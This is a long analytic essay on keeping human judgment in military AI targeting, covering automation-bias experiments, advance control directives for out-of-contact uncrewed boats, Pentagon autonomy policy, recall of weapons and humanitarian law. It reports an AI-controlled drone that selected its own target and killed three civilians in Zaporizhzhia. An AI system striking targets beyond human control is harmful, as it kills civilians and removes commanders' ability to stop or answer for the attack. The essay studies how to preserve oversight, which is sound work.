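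The best recent evidence about future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, the researchers gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the public followed it about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds.

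| Experiment | Participants | How often they gave way | Could they check the AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students with an automated aid | 65% of wrong instructions | Yes, but while steering |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 135 people at a university | 58% of random disagreements | No, only remember |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 people | 67% of random disagreements | No, only remember |
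| Kahn and colleagues, public | 702 people aged 25 or under | 18% of rounds with wrong advice | Yes, against a guide |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 West Point cadets | 8% of rounds with wrong advice | Yes, against a guide |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the measures differ. But the cadets, who gave way least, could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and had nothing else to do. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image they had barely seen, and Skitka's students had accurate gauges but were busy. An officer with two clear images and half an hour is in the cadets' position, but an officer with 86 seconds and a ringing telephone is closer to the students'.

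The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described it as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging because it suggests that future officers would use information about reliability if they had it.

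It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but they were also much better at the task in practice, and the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that distrust of good advice is the more common problem. This figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, which is close enough that its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would be counted as having rejected its advice.

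### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In a few rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and sometimes cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

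Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and a commander will certainly remember whether he approved a strike. But Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a similar result with moral questions. They secretly reversed statements in questionnaires that people had just filled in, and many participants then argued for the opposite of the view they had marked.

Participants in the experiments may well have described their real reasons when nobody had swapped the photographs. But the researchers found little difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Fluency and sincerity are therefore poor evidence that an officer's account after a strike gives his real reasons, which strengthens the case for recording those reasons before the strike.

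Even the reasons people give at the time of a decision may follow the advice they received. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the rest. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing every civilian would mean four million deaths, and sacrificing every soldier would mean six million.

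After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. It then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Between the two rounds of advice, the share of cadets with the robot who gave the total number of deaths as a reason fell from 49 to 22 percent, while the share who gave the protection of civilians rose from 34 to 59 percent. Explanations that amounted to "I did what the assistant told me" never exceeded 8 percent.

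Some of these cadets may have changed their minds for good reasons, since each piece of advice drew attention to something that matters. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. But if the army had asked them whether the assistant had made the decision, nearly all of them would have said no. The human assistant was about as persuasive as the robot, so the effect isn't limited to machines. Unlike a human assistant, though, one program can sway every officer in an army in the same direction at the same time.

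### Asking before the answer appears

One remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged whether defendants were guilty with the help of an AI that gave wrong assessments. The wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgment.

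Making a judgment before getting the AI's answer is not enough to stop people from deferring to it. All of Holbrook's participants answered before the robot did, and most still switched to its answer when it disagreed. But the first answer is useful as a record. If an officer first entered "lorry" and changed it to "launcher" ten seconds after the AI's label appeared, an auditor knows to ask him why.

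The method is harder to use in targeting, because a file only enters the queue if the software has flagged it, so the officer knows the AI's answer before he opens it. An army could deal with this by mixing in files on vehicles it already knows to be lorries, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from launching a strike from them. Airports test their staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of harmless luggage. The planted files would also let the army measure how often each reviewer approves a lorry as a target.

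Long use of the software may weaken this remedy as well. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it. An officer who has spent six months looking at the software's labels may have learned to see launchers where the software would label them. Someone who has not used the software should therefore do some of the checking.

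### A reason against the strike

Writing down a reason helps most when it is a reason against one's own view. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. People are usually too sure, and writing a reason why the answer might be wrong made their confidence more realistic, but writing a reason in its favour did not. A form with only the question "Why is this a launcher?" may therefore do little for the officer's judgment, although the answer still gives an investigator something to examine. It would be better to add "What else could it be, and what would you expect to see if it were?"

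A second person can raise the objection but won't necessarily do so. In a further experiment for NASA, Skitka found that two-person crews missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Two people who see the same label can each assume that the other has checked it.

Armies could instead assign someone to argue against each strike. There is evidence that this improves group decisions, but Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing a part. Everyone knows that an appointed critic has to object, so the others can easily listen politely and carry on. A second officer who studies the images separately, without seeing the label or the first officer's view, has a better chance of really disagreeing. The two then need to argue only about the files they disagree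 on.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest gentler methods, such as requiring a pause for thought before the AI's recommendation appears, or showing it only if the user asks for it. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, although the task was planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

An officer can enter a first judgment in a few seconds and name the best evidence against a strike in perhaps half a minute, but a second independent review roughly doubles the work. If an army has time to add only one of these steps to every strike decision, it should probably have the officer name the best evidence against the strike. It could reserve the second review for strikes near homes and schools, and for a random sample of the rest.

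### Trained staff under fire

No lives were at stake in these experiments, few participants had done the job before, and most sessions were short. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but cadets typically finished the task in 12 minutes, so the study can't show how an officer behaves in the tenth hour of a night shift.

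Trained staff might do better because they know what a launcher looks like, can telephone the radio team, and may have seen the software fail. But real software could be harder to resist than a robot that disagrees half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 50 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

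Working life also changes the effects of accountability. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting and found effects considerably different from those in the laboratory. Having to justify themselves could lead staff to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, and not always the most accurate information. Officers depend on their superiors for promotion, so they may be at least as prone to this.

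In war, trained crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that officers should distrust the machine would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the *Vincennes*.

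Armies could learn much more from their own exercises. They could plant files on vehicles known to be lorries in the queue, and randomly assign reviewers to approve strikes with just a click, after giving a reason in favour, or after giving the best evidence against. They could then count how many lorries and launchers each group approved, and repeat the test with tired reviewers and half the time.

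## Can approval be given in advance for a system that will be out of contact?

An officer can act on evidence against a strike only if he can still communicate with the weapon. If an autonomous boat must go two days without radio contact, he has to decide beforehand what it may do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that he record these decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the directives in which patients say how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide.

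### Too many, too fast or too slow

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes three situations in which people cannot usefully supervise a machine in real time. A person cannot follow every drone in a large swarm. Nobody can consider each step of a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think. And people stop paying attention to an uncrewed submarine that crosses deep ocean at a few knots and rarely does anything.

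Training can make a fighter pilot's reactions faster, but Devitt argues that it cannot speed up careful deliberation, which therefore has to happen at another time. She points out that people often feel responsible for the results of things they started long before, such as the harvest from a garden they planted six months earlier.

The deliberation takes place in simulation, at a speed that suits people. Planners slow the cyber defence until they can examine each decision, and speed up the submarine's voyage so that its rare decisions come close together. For a swarm, they run many tests at full speed and study how the results vary. The team includes the commander, lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. Some wargame software can already corrupt simulated sensor readings and delay messages, which would show a commander what the system does when its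 information is wrong or late.

### A directive for an uncrewed boat

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain and leaves the details to each state. Suppose an enemy ship is laying mines in a strait that ferries also use, and a navy wants to send an armed, uncrewed boat to stop it. Jamming may cut the boat off for up to 48 hours. The directive might look like this:

| Devitt's heading | Entry for the boat |
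|---|---|
| The system | Two torpedoes, sonar and a camera; fuel for ten days; the camera is unreliable in fog |
| Operating conditions | A marked area north of the ferry route, in daylight and clear weather |
| Mission and limits | May attack one minelayer of a named class, if sonar and camera both identify it and no other vessel is within two kilometres |
| Legal framework | Rules of engagement, the legal review of the weapon and the lawyers' advice on this mission |
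| Commander's goals and attitude to risk | Stop the mining, but let a minelayer escape sooner than endanger a ferry |
| Who is responsible for what | The maker for the sonar's tested performance; the commander for the area, target and time limit |
| Safety | Torpedoes lock outside the area, after 48 hours, or if the boat is unsure of its position |
| Damage and retrieval | If damaged, lock the torpedoes and signal for collection |
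| Records | Sensor data, position, software version and every decision to attack or hold fire |

The commander should revise the draft after seeing the simulation results. For example, the first version might not mention other vessels, and in one run the torpedo might hit a ferry that is sheltering from a storm close behind the minelayer. The commander would then add the two-kilometre rule. Devitt also wants commanders to take responsibility for what a system fails to do. If the boat comes across a sinking fishing vessel, it could send a distress call, but that would reveal its position, so the commander also has to decide beforehand whether it should.

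The officer who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the boat thoroughly. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand a summary of its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for using it. She considers whether the whole planning team should share responsibility instead, and compares the case to self-driving cars. Legislation that Australia was considering would make the company behind the software liable for accidents the software caused while driving. She rejects this model for war because force serves political purposes and its legitimacy depends on tracing it to particular people.

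At sea, the boat compares what it detects with the scenarios in the directive, acts within its limits and keeps a log, which it sends when contact resumes. If the boat has sunk a ferry, investigators can use the log to check whether it exceeded its limits or stayed within limits that were badly drawn. A breach would point to the engineers or the testing, while badly drawn limits would point to the commander. The planners can also use the log to improve the next directive.

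Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification and lets others examine it. The directive doesn't make the weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automated cyber defences. Australia, which she uses as a case study, has not adopted the idea.

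### How far the comparison with patients holds

Devitt argues that a commander can decide in advance what a system may do while out of contact, much as a patient decides on treatment in an advance care directive. These directives appeared in the 1970s, mainly so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. In both cases, a person decides while informed and unhurried, for a time when they will be unable to decide, and the decision may result in death.

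The comparison works well for the quality of the decision. According to Devitt, a patient's directive has more legal weight after sustained discussion with medical experts than after a single conversation, and misleading information can undermine its validity. She applies both points to commanders. If an officer's superiors showed him only the successful simulations, he could still sign the boat's directive, but she thinks he would not be morally responsible for what followed because he had not made a free and informed choice.

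The comparison with a patient's advance directive works much less well for the authority to decide. A patient's directive has moral force because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas the minelayer's crew and the ferry's passengers have not agreed to anything. Devitt concedes that signing doesn't put commanders at physical risk, but replies that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the right to decide for others has to come from the law of armed conflict. Ordinary orders are a closer precedent, since an officer who schedules an artillery strike for dawn also decides in advance about people who have not consented.

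Most of the medical directives Devitt describes also refuse treatment, whereas the boat's directive permits an attack. If a patient's directive doesn't cover a situation, doctors will usually treat the patient. The equivalent for the boat would be to hold its fire whenever its directive didn't clearly apply.

Another difference is that somebody at the bedside can question whether the patient's document applies, while nobody can do this for the commander's approval once the boat is out of contact. Suppose a woman has refused a ventilator because she dreads a permanent coma, and then needs one for two days after an allergic reaction. Her sister can tell the doctors that this was not what she meant. But if the minelayer has just rescued 200 passengers from a sinking ferry, the boat will still fire, because the ship is the right class, both sensors identify it, and no other vessel is within two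 kilometres. The commander could add a rule about rescued passengers, but only after thinking of the possibility.

Armies rely on this kind of interpretation too. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a later chapter with the same main title as Devitt's, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe "mission command", which many Western forces use. A commander states the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates use their initiative to achieve that purpose. They judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces.

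One remedy is to put a language model on the boat to interpret the commander's intentions. It might well recognise that rescued passengers affect whether to attack. But the more the model decides for itself, the less the commander's own reasons explain the attack. A model that could cancel attacks but not add them would mostly avoid this problem.

Unlike the patient, who has lost the capacity to choose, the commander can also still decide after the radio link is lost. He may be at headquarters, reading a report that the minelayer is full of passengers, with no way to tell the boat.

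### What the medical evidence suggests

The palliative-care physician Sean Morrison called advance directives "clear, simple, and wrong" in the title of a 2020 article. Devitt cites him and acknowledges a wealth of evidence that directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition, and discussing every combination of disease, prognosis and treatment beforehand is very hard. She also reports that directives have been of some use, for example to dementia patients and to elderly people in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic.

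Other research suggests that people's choices depend on their circumstances when they make them. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2006) interviewed older people before and after a stay in hospital. They wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after the stay than before it, but several months later their wishes had mostly returned to what they were. A commander in a quiet planning room may likewise accept a risk to a ferry that he would refuse while watching the ferry on a screen. But he might also be angrier or more frightened during the battle, so the planning room may still be the better place to decide.

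Human interpreters aren't very reliable either. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted what a patient would want 68 percent of the time. This only slightly weakens the objection that the boat has no interpreter, because the sister may misjudge what the patient would have wanted but still knows what has happened to the patient.

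The best evidence for Devitt's view comes from a randomised trial in Melbourne by Karen Detering and colleagues (2010), in which trained staff helped elderly hospital patients discuss their wishes, with their families where possible. Among patients who died within six months, doctors and families knew and followed the wishes of 86 percent of those who had this help, compared with 30 percent of the others. Careful planning can therefore work much better than a form. But it worked partly because it prepared the people who would be at the bedside, and the boat will have no crew to prepare.

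Devitt's main reply to the medical evidence is that autonomous systems are not human beings and their tasks can be limited. A patient can't choose which illness to have, but a navy can send the boat only to a small area and only against one kind of ship. She adds that the boat cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from the actions it authorises. The point about limiting tasks is persuasive for narrow missions. The point about obedience is less so, because she also calls it an open question whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough, and because strict obedience is the problem when the minelayer is carrying passengers.

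### When the link fails

The US Department of Defense once barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets if they lost contact, under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. If an operator had chosen a truck and jamming then cut the link, the drone could finish attacking that truck, which the operator's reasons still covered, but it could not look for another.

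The Department of Defense left that sentence out of the 2023 version, which instead requires that testing and training provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will complete attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon that is out of contact can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

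In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, welcomes several of the changes. He points out that the 2012 directive limited attacks by time but not by area. In his reading, the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons with no limits on where and when they operate. But he notes that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than the old requirement to "ensure" these things.

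The two versions differ less than this suggests. Under either, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would normally need senior approval, because it would no longer count as purely semi-autonomous. But the old rule stated explicitly what a drone without that approval had to do when the link failed. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive, and that update would be an opportunity to restore the old rule.

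It would also be useful to distinguish between finishing an attack and starting one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats autonomy that takes over when communications fail as one of the most limited kinds, because people can plan for the failure in advance. That classification is reasonable for a drone that continues towards a truck its operator has already examined. But if the drone goes on to search for other trucks nearby, losing the link has turned approval of one strike into approval of a whole class of strikes.

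### Limits that the machine enforces

A directive is of little use if the boat can violate it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a mission plan into rules that a chip inside the machine enforces. A planner writes the order in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with programmed rules. Each rule states a condition and what the machine may or may not do. When an officer approves the plan, the system records who set the limits.

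In one worked example, an imaginary search-and-rescue drone loses its link in the mountains. Staff load the rules before launch, and a chip on the drone blocks any manoeuvre outside them, whether or not the link is working. While the drone is out of contact, its authority ends at the limits set in the plan. When contact resumes, the drone sends back a record of whether the chip allowed or blocked each manoeuvre. If the commander cancels the mission while the link is down, the cancellation takes effect only when the link returns.

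Blycha and colleagues would also let a force require several officers' separate systems to agree before certain kinds of attack. A boat out of contact presumably could not get that agreement, so it could not carry out such attacks until it reconnected. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and the scheme still needs testing. Part of it would build on existing policy in Australia, where the defence department already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and documentation whenever that accountability passes to someone else.

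For the boat in the strait, a chip could enforce the 48-hour limit very reliably, since it needs only a clock. It could also enforce the area's boundary if the boat could determine its position, though an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. But it could not independently check whether a ship was a minelayer, so the rule "attack only this class" would still depend on the sonar and camera software. If that software misidentified a ferry as a minelayer, the chip would permit the attack.

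### How long the reasons last

The boat can respond to some changes by itself. If fog comes down, it can detect the fog and hold its fire. Advance approval is more vulnerable to changes that the boat can't detect, such as a ceasefire or the minelayer's capture by friendly forces. Let *r* be the chance in any hour of a change of this kind that would make the attack wrong. If that chance stays the same from hour to hour, the probability that the commander's reasons still apply after *t* hours is:

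(1 − *r*)^*t*

The table shows the result for a quiet strait, where *r* is 1 in 1,000, and for a strait near heavy fighting, where *r* is 1 in 100.

| Time out of contact | Quiet strait | Near heavy fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 99% | 94% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 79% |
| 48 hours | 95% | 62% |
| One week | 85% | 18% |

A commander who wanted to be 95 percent sure that nothing important had changed could leave the boat out of contact for about 51 hours in the quiet strait, but only about five near the fighting. A 48-hour directive would be reasonable in the strait but reckless near the fighting. These rates are invented, but a navy could estimate real ones by recording, for each patrol, whether the commander learned anything that would have made him cancel the attack.

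A boat that avoids transmitting to stay hidden may still be able to receive broadcasts, and even this limited contact can help. The commander could send a short coded message every few hours to confirm that the directive still applied, and the boat could lock its torpedoes if a message didn't arrive. The commander's approval would then date from the last message, not from when the boat left port. An enemy could disarm the boat by jamming the broadcast, but in the quiet strait, a commander who has chosen to let a minelayer escape rather than endanger a ferry should accept that risk.

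Keeping the time out of contact short is not enough to justify advance approval if civilian objects look like the target. North of the ferry route, the commander may have good reason to believe that any ship with the right sound and shape is an enemy minelayer. He can establish this before the boat leaves, and it will probably still be true the next day. He has no such reason in the valley full of farm lorries, even if he cuts a drone's search there from six hours to ten minutes.

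## What changes when a weapon cannot be recalled or recovered?

Commanders have long sent people and machines beyond their reach with orders to attack. A patrol may lose radio contact in the hills, a bomber crew may take off for a target three hours away, and a drone that loses its link may fly home by itself. Comparisons with these cases make it look normal to approve an attack and let a weapon finish it alone.

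A weapon is recallable if a human can stop or divert it after launch, so that an approver who learns of a reason against the attack can still act on it. It is recoverable if it can come back, or somebody can retrieve it, with its records intact, so that investigators have something to examine. A soldier on patrol can refuse to fire, and when he comes home his superiors can ask him what he saw. Headquarters can order a bomber to turn back. A drone that nobody can contact is not recallable, but it is recoverable if it brings its recordings home.

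In 2019 President Trump halted a missile attack on Iran planned in response to the downing of an American drone (Lewis and Unal, *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, 2019). If he had changed his mind after the launch, whether he could still stop the attack would have depended on the type of missile.

### Which weapons can turn back or come back

| | Can come back with its records | Cannot come back |
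|---|---|---|
| A human can stop or divert it | Piloted bomber; reusable drone with a working link | Loitering munition with an abort function; wire-guided torpedo; laser-guided missile |
| Nobody can stop or divert it | Reusable drone that has lost its link and flies home; uncrewed boat out of contact | One-way drone that finishes an attack alone; torpedo without a wire; ballistic missile |

The bomber's crew can turn back at any point on the way to the target, but once they drop an unguided bomb they can no longer control it. The comparison therefore applies only to the period before release. A one-way drone that nobody can contact has no such period, because launching the drone and releasing the weapon are the same act.

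Loitering munitions are harder to classify. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes them as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target and explode on hitting it. Makers of most existing models say that an operator monitors the munition through a two-way link, has to authorise the strike, and can call off the attack if conditions change. The radar-hunting Harpy is the best-known exception.

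Some loitering munitions may be able to attack with or without an operator. In March 2021 a UN panel appeared to say that forces allied to the Libyan government had used one, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission. But Bode and Watts point out that the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". A munition that destroys itself leaves little evidence to settle such a dispute.

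A reader who commented on their article raised another problem. An operator whose munition is running out of fuel must either blow it up unused, which looks like bad planning, or find something to hit, so he may accept a doubtful target. The pilot of a reusable drone has less reason to do so because he can bring the drone home and try again later.

A submarine can steer some torpedoes through a thin wire that unspools behind them, but if the wire breaks, the torpedo continues on its own and the crew can no longer call it back. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile once it is launched, which is part of what makes a nuclear launch so grave.

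### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian one-way drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station. On the final approach its software selected a target, probably a propane tank, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

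Investigators found no antennas for remote control, so it seems nobody could have stopped the drone even if its operators had learned that people were beside the tanks. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out in the Slovene report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a human pilot can hesitate at the last moment.

Being able to recall the drone would have helped only if someone had been willing to recall it. Unless the Russians had good reason to think the station supplied troops, the attack was wrong when they launched it, and they needed no new information to know that.

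The people who sent the drone could not recover it, but some of its records survived. Ukrainian specialists retrieved a small computer from the wreckage and read unencrypted data on it, including images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system was trained to attack. An inquiry can learn a lot from this about what the software was looking for, but it can't learn who approved the attack or what that person knew about the petrol station. The next drone's data may also be encrypted, so an army cannot rely on wreckage in enemy territory to replace its own record of the approval.

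### The duty to stop an attack

The duty to call off an attack continues after approval. Article 57(2)(b) requires calling it off "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If a family walks into the yard while a missile is on its way to the truck by the farm, anyone who sees them and can still divert the missile may have to do so.

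In Just Security, Mike Schmitt and Matthew King describe how an operator can divert a laser-guided missile in flight, which American forces call a "shift cold". The missile flies towards a spot marked with a laser, so if civilians appear, the operator can move the laser to an empty field and the missile will follow it. Schmitt and King argue that an operator who expects excessive harm, and can send the missile somewhere much safer, almost certainly has a legal obligation to do so.

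The opportunity to divert a weapon in flight is brief and often does not exist. Crews usually cannot redirect satellite-guided bombs, because the point of impact is programmed before release. Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. To divert a weapon, the operator needs clear live video, and someone with enough authority has to know the target's value and who is near the new point of impact. Under American doctrine, the technique is a last resort, and planners should not present it to decision-makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. The commander therefore shouldn't approve a doubtful strike on the assumption that someone can always divert the missile.

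Sometimes a warning comes too late even when the weapon can be diverted. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, report that during the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the CIA warned just after the launch that civilians, possibly including children, were in the area. The missile was a Hellfire, a type that crews can divert in flight, but only seconds remained before impact.

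Two attacks in NATO's 1999 war against Yugoslavia show how people use the power to stop an attack. The ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, published a committee's review of both. In the first, an aircraft launched a bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. NATO's commander said the pilot saw the train less than a second before impact. A German critic, Ekkehard Wenz, studied the cockpit video and argued that the crew had longer. The committee thought the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds even if Wenz was right, and saw no basis for investigating the first bomb.

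The aircraft then circled back and attacked the other end of the bridge, although its pilot knew by then that he had hit a train. The second bomb also hit the train. NATO said the pilot believed he still had to destroy the bridge. The committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless but agreed not to recommend an investigation. The crew had almost no time to act on what they saw before the first bomb hit, but they could have flown home instead of dropping the second.

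Two days later, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica for more than an hour, believing that they belonged to Serb forces. Many were carrying refugees, and about 70 to 75 people died. At about 12:40 somebody questioned whether Serb forces travelled in convoys that large, and at about 13:00 an order went out to suspend attacks until someone could verify the target. People had already died, but the order could still prevent further deaths because the aircraft were dropping their bombs a few at a time. If NATO had sent 20 one-way drones at the convoy at once, with no means of contacting them, the order could not have stopped any of them.

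### Can an army avoid the duty by choosing its weapon?

The treaty cannot require an attacker to do the impossible, and the customary form of the rule requires the attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Cancelling is never feasible after launch if nobody can contact the weapon, so an army might seem to escape the duty by buying weapons of this kind.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues against this, holding that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates the weapon, since that is the last point at which people can make the legal assessment. On this view, a six-hour search for launchers may be a six-hour attack, and the duty to stop it applies throughout. Instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own, so a commander who has signed an advance control directive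 must still take other precautions. The ICRC also holds that what is feasible depends partly on the choice of weapon. If the commander could have used one that allows a human to intervene and so spare civilians, the rules on precautions may require him to use it.

States disagree about when an attack begins, as the ICRC acknowledges. But the argument about choosing weapons does not depend on the answer, because the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons applies before any launch. If two drones are available for the strike on the truck and only one has a working link, the commander needs a reason to send the one without it. Not having to watch the drone because it cannot be called back is plainly not a reason.

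The legal scholar Adil Haque gives a moral reason for the continuing duty. In Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, he argues that if you set an instrument in motion and still control it, allowing it to harm people is morally comparable to harming them yourself. An operator who sees the family enter the yard and keeps the laser on the truck has made a second decision that needs its own justification. If the weapon cannot be recalled, the operator makes only one decision, and its justification must account for everything that might happen before impact.

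Recall can also cause damage, because a diverted missile has to land somewhere. Schmitt and King say that redirecting it continues the original attack, so aiming it at an empty car park is not an attack on a civilian object. Haque agrees with the result but thinks the argument is too broad, since an operator could also use it to defend steering the missile at a popular singer to demoralise the enemy's population. He suggests instead that an operator who diverts a missile only to spare civilians is ending an attack, because the law defines an attack as violence against the adversary and the diversion is not directed at the adversary.

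A link that lets one side redirect a missile may also let the enemy redirect it. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise, describes a hypothetical state that hacks into the network controlling an incoming missile and sends the missile back towards a civilian neighbourhood. Encryption makes this harder, but an enemy can also jam the link or use its signals to find the operator. These risks are reasons to send a weapon that works without contact, but they don't make the attack easier to justify if the commander cannot tell whether civilians will be there when the weapon arrives.

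### The rule that a lost weapon must become harmless

Governments faced a version of this problem more than a century ago. Naval mines explode when a ship touches them, whoever owns the ship, and some drift. At The Hague in 1907, states agreed that they could not ban them but could restrict them. Article I of the convention, which the US State Department reproduces, forbids navies to:

- lay unanchored mines that do not become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
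- lay anchored mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- use torpedoes that do not become harmless when they miss

The rule requires the danger to end soon after the navy's control does, but it does not require the navy to steer the torpedo or retrieve the mine. For anchored mines, another article requires navies to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If navies stop watching the mines, they must warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

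The convention binds states only if every country fighting in the war has joined, and the historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has not strictly applied in any war since. Its mine rules cover only mines that explode on contact, not modern ones that react to a passing ship's noise or magnetism. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

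The ICRC has proposed a similar rule for autonomous weapons, to be included in the treaty that governments have been discussing in Geneva. If the user cannot switch a weapon off, it should destroy or disable itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. Existing law does not require this of all such weapons. The rule would be particularly useful at sea, where a torpedo that misses a minelayer might otherwise keep searching and hit a ferry.

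But this kind of safeguard protects ships the torpedo might hit later, not the one it is already approaching. A one-way drone that disables itself after 30 minutes but reaches the farm after 12 will still strike the truck, even if a family has just walked into the yard. A drone that disables itself over land also falls on whatever is below.

### How long may a weapon fly?

A calculation can show how much recall is worth. Suppose an officer has just checked the truck and found no reason to call off the strike. Each minute, there is a 1 percent chance that something will make the attack wrong, such as the crew surrendering or the family coming home. If the weapon can be recalled, an operator notices 80 percent of these changes in time to divert the weapon. The officer will accept at most a 2 percent risk that the weapon hits after an undetected change.

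Let *r* be the chance of a change in any minute, *c* the share of changes that the operator catches, and *t* the flight time in minutes. The risk is:

(1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*)

Without recall, *c* is zero. After two minutes the risk is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2 percent, so the officer should not approve a longer flight. With recall, only a fifth of the changes go undetected, so the risk stays within the limit until the chance of a change reaches 10 percent, which takes a little over ten minutes.

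| Share of changes the operator catches | Longest flight within the 2 percent limit |
|---|---|
| None (no recall) | 2 minutes |
| 50 percent | 4 minutes |
| 80 percent | 10 minutes |
| 95 percent | 51 minutes |

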